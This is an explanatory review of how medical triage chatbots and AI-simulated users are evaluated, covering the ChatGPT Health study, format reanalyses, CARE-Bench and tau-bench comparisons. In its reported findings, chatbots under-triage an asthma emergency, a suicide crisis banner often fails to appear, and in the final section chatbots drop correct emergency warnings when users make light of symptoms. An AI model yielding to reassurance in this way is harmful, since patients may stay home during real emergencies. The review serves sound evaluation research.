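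The rankings also changed. After an adjustment for the difficulty of the cases each tool could handle, Drugs.com fell from first to joint seventh among the 12 symptom checkers, and NHS 111 rose from eighth to joint first. GPT-4 led the language models on both sets, but Llama 2 rose from last to second. The models were only about three points apart on the new cases, so chance could easily account for their order. Still, if different symptom checkers come first on two sets of scripted cases, at least one set will be a poor guide to which checker works best with users.

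Drawing cases in proportion to ordinary use also leaves very few emergencies. The language models' 50.0% on emergencies is five right answers out of ten, on two cases. At the same rate, a set would need about 1,125 cases to include 50 emergencies. It is more practical to include extra emergencies, report each urgency level separately and weight the results by how often each level occurs in ordinary use.

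### The person who enters the case

A symptom checker asks its own questions, so someone has to choose answers based on the written case. Meczner, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers*, measured how much the result depends on who enters the case. Groups of three testers without medical training entered the same 114 cases into Healthily, a symptom checker. When the testers chose the main complaint themselves, all three received the same top diagnosis in 36 cases. When the researchers fixed the main complaint and told the testers to answer no to any symptom the case did not mention, all three received the same top diagnosis in 73.

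The three testers followed these strict instructions and used the same product and descriptions, yet one got the right diagnosis in 43.9% of cases, another in 50.9% and the third in 57.0%. Counting a case as correct if any tester got it right would have raised the score from the average of 50.6% to 63.2%. The symptom checkers in the RepVig comparison benefited from a similar rule, with two testers instead of three.

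Some of the differences between testers came from mistakes and some from gaps in the cases. One case mentioned several sexual partners without stating whether the patient used protection, so testers had to guess when answering Healthily's question about it. A real patient would have known. Healthily paid for the study and employs the investigators, so they had an interest in blaming a low score on something other than the product. But the disagreement between testers is a count, which is harder to attribute to bias.

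Testing conditions probably also explain part of the range in symptom checkers' accuracy, which ran from 11.5% to 90.0% in the 2025 review by Kopka and colleagues. Symptomate alone scored 11.5% in one study and 77.8% in another. The study with the low score used six levels of urgency, while most studies used three. A random guess would be right 17% of the time with six levels and 33% with three.

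The same review found a narrower range for language models, but this does not show that they are more consistent, because few studies had tested them and three of those used the 2015 cases or cases modelled on those. The reviewers found a high or unclear risk of bias in 17 of their 19 studies, most often because the studies used invented, clear-cut cases.

### ChatGPT Health and the four emergency cases

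A tester can paste a whole case into a language model, which removes the problem with menus, but still has to decide how the model should answer. That decision is central to a dispute about ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it within days of the launch and published the results in Nature Medicine as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

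The study used two versions of each of 30 clinical situations. One contained only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as blood pressure or laboratory results. Each of the 60 cases was run 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This gave 960 replies. Three physicians had set the right answers using clinical guidelines, and their independent ratings agreed closely.

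The prompt required ChatGPT Health to rely only on the information in the message, explain its view in at most 150 words, choose one of four letters and state its confidence. The letters stood for monitoring at home (A), seeing a doctor within weeks (B), seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (C) and going to the emergency department now (D). ChatGPT Health had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question.

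ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent letter than D in 33 of the 64 replies to emergencies, or 52%. This figure made headlines, but it rests on four of the 60 cases: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, each with and without measurements. In another 24 cases, the physicians accepted either the emergency department or a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours, and ChatGPT Health almost always chose one of the two.

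The asthma case accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The patient has been wheezing for 12 hours, and four uses of a rescue inhaler have brought only partial relief. In the version with measurements, the patient's blood carbon dioxide is also raised, which can mean that breathing is starting to fail. ChatGPT Health tended to reason that someone who could still speak in full sentences was not in immediate danger.

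A peer reviewer pointed out that 16 variants of one case are not the same as 16 different emergencies, and that most of the variations had barely changed the answers. In response to another of the reviewer's comments, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 of these replies right. Including them lowered the share of emergency replies that under-triaged the patient from about one in two to about one in six. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health fails in real emergencies, because both depend on which conditions the researchers chose.

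Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT Health recognises classic emergencies but misses those where the danger lies in how the illness is likely to develop. That fits the results, although the study included only two conditions of the second kind. The researchers also ran the textbook cases about two weeks later, by which time OpenAI may have changed the model.

The scoring could hide changes as well as exaggerate them. When family or friends had played down the symptoms, some replies to borderline cases became less urgent without losing a mark, because those cases had two acceptable answers.

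In ten of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts, a banner offering a suicide crisis line never appeared. The banner also appeared less consistently when the patient had thought of a method than in one case where the patient had not, even though thinking of a method suggests higher risk. This worrying result did not depend on the letters.

### Objections to the forced letter

The same reviewer objected that patients do not write prompts like these, and suggested letting ChatGPT Health answer freely and assigning its answers to the four levels afterwards. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a fixed format made the results reproducible and left less room for interpretation. They acknowledged that they had not tried any other wording, and added to the paper that an answer limited to one letter cannot capture hedged advice.

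They also argued that the error rates were probably a lower bound on those in real use, because the cases were complete and well organised. This is plausible for people who leave out symptoms, but less clear for people who would have answered a question that the prompt told ChatGPT Health not to ask. According to Pulse, OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

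Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested whether evaluation format affected triage scores. They began with 17 cases that they had AI models write under a physician's direction. Five models scored 63.6% with exam-style instructions and 70.1% when they received patient-style messages and could answer freely.

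The effect was much larger on the asthma case. Each model answered the same case 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to answer with a letter and 25 times in free text. Gemini 3 Flash went from 6 to 25 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 25. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right every time in both formats. For three of the five models, a test requiring letter answers would have shown a serious failure that did not appear when the model wrote a normal reply.

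The researchers first published these results alone, under a title that attributed triage failure to the format rather than the models' capability. But the results came from their own asthma case, and GPT-5.2 behaved differently on the asthma case from the ChatGPT Health study. Given the original prompt without measurements, it chose emergency care in all 16 variants. When the researchers removed the instructions on how to answer, its free-text replies were graded as less urgent.

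### The original cases in four formats

Fraile Navarro and colleagues then ran all 60 original cases through six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An AI model instructed to keep every fact rewrote each case as a patient's message, and a physician checked the rewrites. This let the researchers vary the wording and the answer format separately.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
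|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's message | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time, patient-style messages with free-text answers scored about three points below the original prompt, and the same messages with a single-letter answer scored highest. Patient wording raised the score when the model had to choose a letter and lowered it when the model could write freely, so an evaluator could not correct for the format by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

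The overall differences are small, and the statistical tests did not account for the cases coming in related pairs. The best-supported difference is the gap of almost six points between letter answers and free-text answers on the patient-style messages. Results also varied by model, with Claude Opus scoring nine points lower with patient-style free text than with the original prompt and GPT-5.4 scoring slightly higher.

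The scores in the emergency column change far more, but they come from only four cases. All six models recognised ketoacidosis in every format when the case included laboratory results. Without the results, they chose the emergency department in all 12 runs when they had to answer with a letter, but in only three or six of 12 in free text, depending on who graded the answers. In every format, most answers to the asthma case without measurements counted as under-triage.

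So the same six models could appear to under-triage 17% or 50% of emergencies. The 50% figure almost matches the one reported for ChatGPT Health, although the researchers reached it in the opposite way, by no longer requiring the models to answer with a letter.

### How a sensible reply becomes an error

When a reply is free text, a grader has to decide which of the four levels it recommends. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two AI models as graders, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and averaged their decisions. They told both models to grade the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if things changed.

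The replies to the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results show the effect of this instruction. The models typically wrote that the symptoms looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check glucose and ketones now, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or could not be checked. The graders often classified this advice as C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours), which counts as under-triage.

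The scale has no level for "today", so the graders had to round the advice up to "now" or down to "within 24 to 48 hours". All 48 under-triage grades in this format were Cs. A patient who followed one of these replies and could not test for ketones would have ended up in the emergency department, which was the correct answer.

By a rough keyword count, about 60% of all free-text replies to the patient-style messages made urgent care conditional on information the model did not have, and 37% contained at least one question. This suggests that the first reply was often the start of a conversation, although the researchers had to grade it as a final decision.

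Conditional advice can still do harm, because it depends on the patient reading to the end, having a glucose meter or understanding what counts as breathlessness, and then acting. A grader who ignores the conditions may be too harsh on the model. Giving full credit for them assumes that the patient will carry them out, and only a study with people can show how often patients do.

The two AI graders also disagreed with each other. On the four emergency cases, one marked 54% of the free-text replies as under-triage and the other marked 46%. A physician who co-authored the paper then reviewed 24 replies, chosen to include many difficult ones. The physician looked again at the 15 most contested replies and always agreed with at least one AI grader about what the model had recommended. But the physician's own choice of care fell within the range accepted by the original study in only six of the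 15.

Much of the disagreement over the contested replies was about the right answer, not how to read the model's advice. The asthma case is a likely example. Raised carbon dioxide is a strong reason to go to the emergency department, but the version without measurements omits it and keeps the same expert answer. The co-author did not think emergency care was the only defensible choice there. One physician's view does not overturn the original panel's, but it makes these cases a weak basis for a general failure rate.

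Simple software can also distort a grade. In a side experiment, the researchers used a program to pick out the recommended level of care from each reply. The program's first version could not handle some models' text formatting, so it recorded over-triage that had not happened.

### Whether the format explains ChatGPT Health's errors

Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that a rate that changes this much with the output format is "a property of the measurement rather than of the models". Their design does not support so strong a claim, as they partly acknowledge, because each format produced a new reply. A model that chose D as a letter and wrote "be seen today" in free text may have given different advice, rather than the same advice in a format that led to a different grade.

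They also tested only other models, through a direct connection, and not ChatGPT Health. This matters because being forced to answer with a letter cannot easily explain ChatGPT Health's worst result. On the asthma case with measurements, it gave a less urgent answer in 13 of 16 variants. The six newer models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs of the standard variant, in the same format, while ChatGPT Health gave a less urgent answer on that variant. According to the study log of Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health was running on a version of GPT-5-mini, a smaller model.

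The reanalysis may also understate how often the newer models fail, because the comparison of four formats left out the variants in which family or friends play down the symptoms. In a separate check on ketoacidosis without laboratory results, Claude Opus recommended emergency care in all eight variants where nobody played down the symptoms, but in only one of the eight where family or friends did.

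The evidence therefore indicates that ChatGPT Health handled this asthma case badly in January 2026, and probably not just because of the letters. Very little evidence supports the broader claim that consumer chatbots miss half of all emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues do not seem to have replied publicly to the reanalysis, so their answers to the peer reviewers remain their fullest defence of the format.

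### HealthBench and CARE-Bench

Two larger tests don't require the model to answer with a letter. OpenAI's HealthBench covers many health topics, including when to refer someone to emergency care. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, 262 physicians listed types of situation, which OpenAI turned into 5,000 synthetic conversations. The model replies in its own words, and a grader checks the reply against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should or should not contain.

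A rubric works much better than a letter for scoring conditional advice. For ketoacidosis, a rubric could give separate credit for naming the condition, telling the patient to check ketones, and explaining when to go to hospital. A reply that did all three would score well, but the graders in the four-format comparison might have marked it as a failure.

A reply can earn credit for many good sentences and still leave the reader unsure what to do. Hua and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT's reply to their one-line message about feeling dizzy. It starts with advice to sit down and sip water, followed by a long list of reasons to call an ambulance, then common causes, and finally its questions. Nearly all of this is medically reasonable, but a dizzy person would have to read the whole reply to find out that the most useful next step is to answer the questions.

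CARE-Bench, their own test, avoids this problem by grading only which of four actions a reply communicates. One of the four is asking for more information, which the ChatGPT Health prompt ruled out. When more information was needed, the 11 models that Hua and colleagues tested asked for it only 19.0% of the time. Most often, they recommended a non-urgent visit to a doctor instead. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised the rate of asking to 33.5%.

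The models also did better at the final stage of a case, when they had every fact. With the instruction, their average accuracy was 58.4% across all stages of the publicly released test cases and 73.9% at the final stage. They got every stage right in only 34.9% of cases. A traditional scenario test resembles the final stage, so it leaves out most of the difficulty that Hua and colleagues found.

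The results separate different kinds of error, which makes them more useful than a single accuracy figure. With the short instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in only 9.8% of urgent situations, but it recommended professional care in 56.9% of the situations that did not yet call for it. The model listed as Gemini Pro made unnecessary recommendations much less often (14.6%) but missed 37.3% of the urgent situations. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a missed emergency does compared with an unnecessary appointment.

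CARE-Bench results still depend on the testers' choices. On its main measure, which gives the four actions equal weight, Llama 4 Scout came first without the short instruction and tenth of 11 with it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved from sixth to first. On plain accuracy, Claude Haiku led both times. Many models' uncertainty ranges overlap, and Hua and colleagues advise against reading the results as a ranking. They also limited replies to about 225 words, which may have cut off some replies before the recommendation.

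Another concern is that no panel of experienced clinicians decided the correct answers, and the study's checks do not replace one. GPT-5.5 drafted and revised the cases and their correct actions from real medical exchanges. A doctoral student in public health checked the cases that GPT-5.5 had flagged, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgement. GPT-5.5 also graded the replies and was one of the models under test. The two people who checked a sample of its grades found no sign that it favoured OpenAI's models.

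### What patient-like wording can fix

Patient-like wording removes clinical phrases that would never appear in a real message, and taking whole cases from patients also brings in the complaints people actually have. The wording may affect accuracy less than expected. In the four-format comparison, models answering multiple-choice questions did slightly better with patient-style messages than with the original text, so they could evidently understand the patient's version when it contained all the same facts.

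But the messages were unusually complete. In one, the patient with ketoacidosis reports blood pressure, breathing rate, blood pH and "something called the anion gap". Few people would type all that, and many leave out much simpler facts. Rewriting can also accidentally change a case. The physician who checked the 60 rewrites rejected eight, four because they softened signs of urgency.

Even the RepVig cases are tidier than real messages. The researchers excluded posts with too little detail to judge their urgency, such as a single sentence about foot pain, because two physicians needed to agree on an answer. This leaves out the people for whom a good chatbot would begin with a question.

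Natural wording does not give the model a second turn either. In CARE-Bench, as in other fixed scripts, a good question gets the model no more information than a poor one. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's answers in advance, so that a model can ask whether the inhaler helped or what the glucose reading was and then revise its advice. This would work for the questions the case writers anticipate, but a person or a program would have to play the patient to answer any others.

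## Simulated users and how closely they match people

A simulated user is a second AI model that writes the patient's messages during the conversation, so it can answer questions the case writer didn't foresee. The results will predict how well real users do only if the simulated user omits, misunderstands and ignores roughly the same things as real users.

### How researchers build a simulated user

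*A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) treats building a simulated patient as two separate problems. Researchers need a medically sound patient and a model that expresses that patient's condition throughout a conversation.

Building a simulated user usually starts with deciding what information to withhold. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of chat assistants, splits each medical case into the patient's opening message, a private list of facts, and material used only for scoring. The assistant learns a private fact only when the simulated patient mentions it. Only the graders have the diagnosis, unless the patient already knows it. The simulated patient may not fill gaps in the original case, so if the case doesn't mention allergies, the patient may not claim to have none. Otherwise, the model playing the patient could invent a fact that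 changes the right answer.

The researchers then add a persona, which sets how the patient talks. PatientSim, a simulator that several medical tests have adopted, varies the patient's personality, language fluency, memory and confusion. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) adds vagueness as a separate trait, because people with a good memory and fluent English may still describe their symptoms too loosely to be useful. PersonaChatBench pairs each of 200 cases with five personas and a neutral version, for 1,200 conversations per assistant. The illness stays the same across all six versions of a case, so any difference in the results comes from how the patient communicates.

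Another set of rules controls what the patient reveals and when. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test built on online consultations, gives the simulated patient a list of topics and a condition for raising each one. The patient answers the doctor's question first, then raises at most one new topic per message. These rules can largely determine how hard the test is. A patient who reveals facts only when asked tests whether the model can take a history, but one who lists every symptom in the first message turns the conversation back into a scripted scenario.

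The simulator also needs a stopping rule. A simulated patient in TeleMedBench ends the conversation once the agenda is finished, the doctor has explained what to do next, and no questions remain. Real people often leave much earlier, for instance after reading the first line of a long reply. Many tests also cap the number of messages.

Finally, a grader, which can be a program, a clinician or another AI model, compares the outcome with the expert answer. In most medical tests, the grader scores the assistant's diagnosis or advice. Such a test can detect the accuracy lost when patients leave out facts. It can detect the second loss in the Oxford trial, where people didn't use a correct suggestion, only if the simulated user also has to make the final decision.

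Later medical simulations followed the design of two early ones. *MoBayes* (2026) describes AgentClinic, from 2024, as having one component that plays the patient, another that supplies test results, and a moderator. The Oxford researchers adapted the patient instructions for their own simulation from CRAFT-MD, which appeared in a journal in 2025.

### The simulated patients in the Oxford trial

Bean and colleagues reran their trial with GPT-4o in place of the participants. Each simulated patient received one of the ten cases, consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and then answered the same two questions as the participants. The researchers ran each pairing of case and model ten times, for 300 conversations in total.

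| | Models alone | Simulated patients using the models | People using the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right disposition | 56.3% | 57.3% | about 43% |
| Names a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | at most 34.5% |

For dispositions, the simulated patients did as well as the models alone, so a developer who relied on the simulated patients would have found no interaction gap. With people, the gap was about 13 percentage points. For conditions, the gap was 34 points with simulated patients and at least 60 points with people.

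The simulated patients probably did better because GPT-4o has a lot of medical knowledge. It was told that it had none and that it should use simple words, keep its messages short and invent no symptoms, but instructions can't remove that knowledge. When an assistant suggested three conditions, the simulated patients could probably often pick the one that fitted. If they also listed more conditions than people did, that would have raised their scores further, because the marking rule required only one match.

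The simulated patients also varied far less than people. For 26 of the 30 case-model pairs, the dispositions were either all correct or all wrong across the ten conversations. Because repeated runs gave such similar results, the 300 conversations contain much less information than 300 separate patients would provide, and the 57.3% is a rougher estimate than it looks.

A simulator could get people's overall scores wrong and still identify the cases they find hard. Bean and colleagues tested this by fitting a line that predicts people's scores on each case from the simulated patients' scores. For dispositions, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. Because nearly all the simulated scores were either 0% or 100%, a slope of 0.33 means people scored roughly 33 percentage points higher on the cases the simulated patients got right than on those they got wrong.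 That difference is useful, but the uncertainty is large (plus or minus 0.25 for GPT-4o and more for the other two), and only GPT-4o's slope is clearly above zero.

For conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01. People did no better on the cases in which simulated patients tended to name a relevant condition. With only ten cases per model, a moderate relationship could still exist, but these results don't suggest that a developer could have used the simulated patients to find the conditions people would miss.

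### Replacing simulated customers with people

The most thorough comparisons of simulated users with people come from customer service. τ-bench tests whether an AI agent can handle requests to a shop or an airline. The simulated customer gets instructions that the agent can't see, for example to return an air purifier or book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent can look up and change records in a database and has to follow the company's policies. A program then checks whether the database is in the expected state. τ-bench tests carrying out requests rather than giving advice, but it has the same parts as a medical simulation, and researchers can replace the simulated customer with a person without changing anything else.

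In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 US adults play the customer across all 165 tasks, with three different people for each task. They also had 31 AI models play the customer in the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

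Differences in how people and GPT-4o wrote may explain this result. In the air purifier task, the agent asked the customer for a name and ZIP code. The person typed only those, gave further details only when the agent asked, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full, friendly sentences and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. When an agent pulled up the wrong booking, one person replied "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it, whereas GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do.

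Zhou and colleagues summarise the resemblance to people in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores:

User-Sim Index = (style + information + clarification + reaction to errors + match on outcomes + match on ratings) / 6

The first four scores compare how often simulated and real customers show behaviours such as writing very short messages, volunteering order numbers, expressing uncertainty or complaining. For each behaviour, the researchers double the smaller of the two rates, divide by the sum of both and multiply by 100, so identical rates score 100. Politeness rates of 15.3% and 49.0% score 100 × (2 × 15.3) / (15.3 + 49.0), or about 48.

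For the outcome score, the researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compare the agent's success rate with the simulator to its success rate with people at each level. They average the absolute differences and subtract the result from 100. The last score compares the ratings that AI models and people gave the agent in a survey after the conversation.

On the index, one group of people scored 92.7 when compared with another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Except among OpenAI's models, more capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

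The index is a useful summary of how closely a simulator resembles people, but it is a poor guide for predicting success rates because only one of its six parts concerns them. GPT-4o scored 31.5 out of 100 on style, yet its success rates differed from people's by an average of 9.6 points, not much more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index but a larger average difference of 11.9 points. These differences are small relative to their uncertainty, but a simulator can evidently sound quite unlike a customer and still give about the right success rate at each level of difficulty.

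Prompting a simulator to act more like a person can make its predictions worse. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. Its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its average error on success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. The test used one prompt on a small set of tasks, and a different prompt might do better.

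Simulated customers were even worse at judging the service. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more humanlike than people did and reported more willingness to use it again. The automatic check of the database didn't match people's opinions either. People judged 71% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and a third of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. The 63.6% and 77.8% therefore measure whether the agent left the expected records, not whether the customer got what they wanted.

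### Why the two customer-service studies disagree

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, also replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with people, but they found errors in both directions. They used GPT-4o as the agent throughout. To select tasks, they first ran the retail tasks five times each with GPT-4o as the customer too, then chose three tasks at each level of success, from zero to five successful runs. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, mostly in groups of about 40, and gave each person four of the 18 selected tasks.

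The agent succeeded with US participants 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded with simulated customers three times out of five. The simulation therefore underestimated success by 31 percentage points on the hardest tasks and overestimated it by 21 points on the moderately difficult ones. The average error across all six levels was 15.1 points.

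Seshadri and colleagues chose tasks by their simulated scores, which made it almost inevitable that the simulation would underestimate success with people on some tasks and overestimate it on others. People can only match or exceed a score of 0%, and can only match or fall below a score of 100%. Chance adds to the effect. A task that the agent completes for a simulated customer 20% of the time on average will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time, and so count as a 0% task. Running the simulation again on the same 18 tasks would show how much of the error is due to chance, because the agent would complete some of the 0% tasks the second time.

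Zhou and colleagues' comparison of 63.6% with 77.8% averages over all the tasks, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, whereas Seshadri and colleagues report each level of difficulty separately. If their results are averaged in the same way, with three tasks at each level, the simulated average is 50% by design, and the US participants' average was 45.2%. Both studies therefore indicate that simulated customers tend to make the agent look somewhat better overall, though the difference is smaller in the second study. Seshadri and colleagues' results also show that this average can hide large errors on particular tasks.

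The study also shows that one simulated customer can't represent everyone. Among US participants, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among the Black participants, the success rate was lowest for those aged 55 and over, at 33.4%, though there were only 22 of them. Differences between countries were smaller and could be due to chance. A developer who tested only with the standard simulator would get a single score, which wouldn't show that some customers were getting worse service.

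Conversations with simulated customers can also fail for different reasons than conversations with people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind. The agent was responsible for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people, where the customer was usually the cause. A developer working from the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's mistakes in carrying out requests, whereas the failures with people suggest giving priority to helping customers who misunderstand something or forget part of what they came for.

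An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the user. When Seshadri and colleagues changed the simulated customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. If two companies test their agents with different simulators, a nine-point difference between the agents' scores may be due entirely to the simulators.

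### Passing for human and predicting what people do

A medical simulator published in July 2026 is much harder to tell from a person. Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026), in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot and found that patients varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. Their simulator separately handles the medical facts, the patient's emotional state, the patient's strategy in the conversation and the writing style. Fifteen people tried to tell its conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Most of the researchers work at Verily Health, which has its own health assistant.

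The researchers used five personas and 1,164 cases graded by clinicians to test how well four language models judged urgency. The patient's communication style significantly changed the results, which a single fixed script could not have shown. This finding supports their argument that tests with articulate, cooperative patients are too easy.

The graders behind the 55% result judged whether a person could plausibly have written a given conversation, so the result doesn't show that the simulator predicts how people will fare. To predict that, the simulated patients as a group have to resemble the real patients as a group. If a simulator perfectly imitated one articulate patient a hundred times with slightly different wording, each conversation would pass for human, but none would show what happens when patients forget to mention their diabetes.

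What people do after the conversation also matters. Two people could have identical transcripts even if only one of them then went to hospital. Judges who read only the transcripts therefore couldn't check whether simulated patients choose to go to hospital as often as real patients do.

Other studies have also found measurable differences between simulated and real people. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, created 44 virtual patients for training clinicians in communication. Participants did worse than chance at identifying the virtual patients' replies, but across more than 2,000 conversation turns, the virtual patients wrote more formally and varied less in emotion than real people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares simulated conversations with about 1,000 real ones in 16 areas of chatbot use. Simulated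 users tended to lack the friction that people bring to a conversation, and their performance varied by area, so a simulator that works for travel bookings may not work for health.

Simulated users can differ from real people even more in their decisions than in their style. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) uses 2,790 real sales conversations with known purchase outcomes. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. The simulation was least accurate for people who decided not to buy. The equivalent in medicine would be patients who read the advice and decide not to follow it, and they are one of the main reasons to test with real people.

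Simulated users may also be better than real users at spotting mistakes. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to write the user's next message in 1,777 real ChatGPT conversations where the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while Luna pushed back after 27.1% of both.

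Luna's objections depended mostly on whether the assistant was right. Luna objected 16% of the time when the assistant endorsed a correct belief and 58% of the time when it endorsed a mistaken one, even though Luna was supposed to be playing the person who held that belief. Real users objected 7% and 12% of the time, respectively. AI models judged both who was right and who had objected, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the contrast is large.

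This flaw is serious in medical tests because it can make a chatbot look safer than it is. If the chatbot agrees that a dangerous symptom is nothing to worry about, most people would accept the reassurance, but a simulated patient may object and give the chatbot a chance to correct itself. When Huang told Luna to use only the knowledge the user had shown, its rate of objecting to mistaken endorsements fell from 57% to 41%, still far above the rate for people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 responded to disagreement much as people did, but they pushed back more than twice as often overall.

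### Predicting when people rely on an answer

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested a much simpler prediction, how often people rely on an AI's answer. The human data came from Rel-A.I., an experiment by researchers who had also worked on *Relying on the Unreliable*, the earlier study of confident wording. Participants saw only the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up themselves. The published results give 15 reliance rates, one for each combination of five subjects and three levels of confidence in the wording. Wang and Hu gave language models the same choice and compared their rates with people's.

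Several models relied on either most answers or almost none, and confident wording affected them much less than it affected people. On college mathematics questions, people relied on 90% of the most confidently worded answers and 15% of the least confidently worded. Phi-3.5-mini relied on 95% and 83%, respectively, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model relied on 5% and none. A smaller Qwen model looked up every answer instead of relying on the ones it was given.

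Wang and Hu then measured the models' preferences more carefully, by reading the probability each model assigned to each of the two options and averaging over both orders of presentation. Mistral Small was the most accurate model, but its reliance rates still differed from people's by 22.5 points on average.

For many purposes, the differences between conditions matter more than the level in each one, for example whether people trust an AI more about mathematics than about law. Mistral Small's estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points on average. Wang and Hu calculate that repeating the experiment with another group of people would give an error of about 3.5 points. Assuming that the subject makes no difference would give an error of 4.6 points, so for this question a researcher would have done better to make that assumption than to run the simulation.

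The models did better at ranking all 15 conditions. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with people's, where 1 would mean the same order, although its reliance rates were off by 31 percentage points on average. Most of that match comes from the unsurprising effect of confident wording, which increases reliance. Ranking the conditions by confidence alone gives a correlation of 0.94.

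The test used only open models from 2024, and the human results came from just 50 people. Current models might do much better. Still, the task was about the easiest for a simulated user to reproduce, with one choice between two options and no conversation.

### What simulated users are good for

Simulated users are much more useful for finding out how a chatbot can fail than for estimating how often it will. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) used them to test three health chatbots on WhatsApp. One helps teachers and parents in South Africa deal with children's hearing problems, another coaches women with diabetes in Kenya, and the third screens people in India for a breathing-exercise programme.

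Local experts who ran the chatbots used samples of earlier conversations to shape the personas. The simulated users included parents short of time, women who could eat only what their work canteen served, and people who typed a mixture of Hindi and English and knew their pills only by colour and shape. Each persona was paired with a situation, such as a child with an ear infection who develops a stiff neck. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the user's messages for up to ten turns, and another model checked the conversation for safety problems. Simulated users tend to be too cooperative, so Mittal and colleagues specified when the personas should resist advice or play down their symptoms.

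Over more than 5,000 turns, the chatbots showed a dangerous pattern of correctly recognising an emergency and then withdrawing the warning when the user made light of it, even though the user had added no new medical information. One agreed that a child with an ear infection, a bad headache and sensitivity to light could wait until morning. Another agreed that a baby moving less at 32 weeks of pregnancy "can be normal" because the user thought babies sleep a lot. The problem appeared in general models from OpenAI and Anthropic and in MedGemma, a model adapted for medicine.

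A single-message test could not have found this, because the first reply here was right and would have earned full marks. In the ChatGPT Health study, the prompt already included the relatives' reassuring remarks, so the model had no earlier warning to take back.

The researchers told the simulated users to play down their symptoms, so the tests don't show how often this happens to real users. They also don't show how many people would stay at home as a result. But developers can see without a precise rate that a chatbot should not withdraw a warning about possible meningitis because it is late at night. The teams adjusted the chatbots to these particular conversations over two to four rounds of testing, so passing the later rounds is weaker evidence of safety. The two lead authors work for UserTrace, the company behind the framework, so they have an interest in recommending it.

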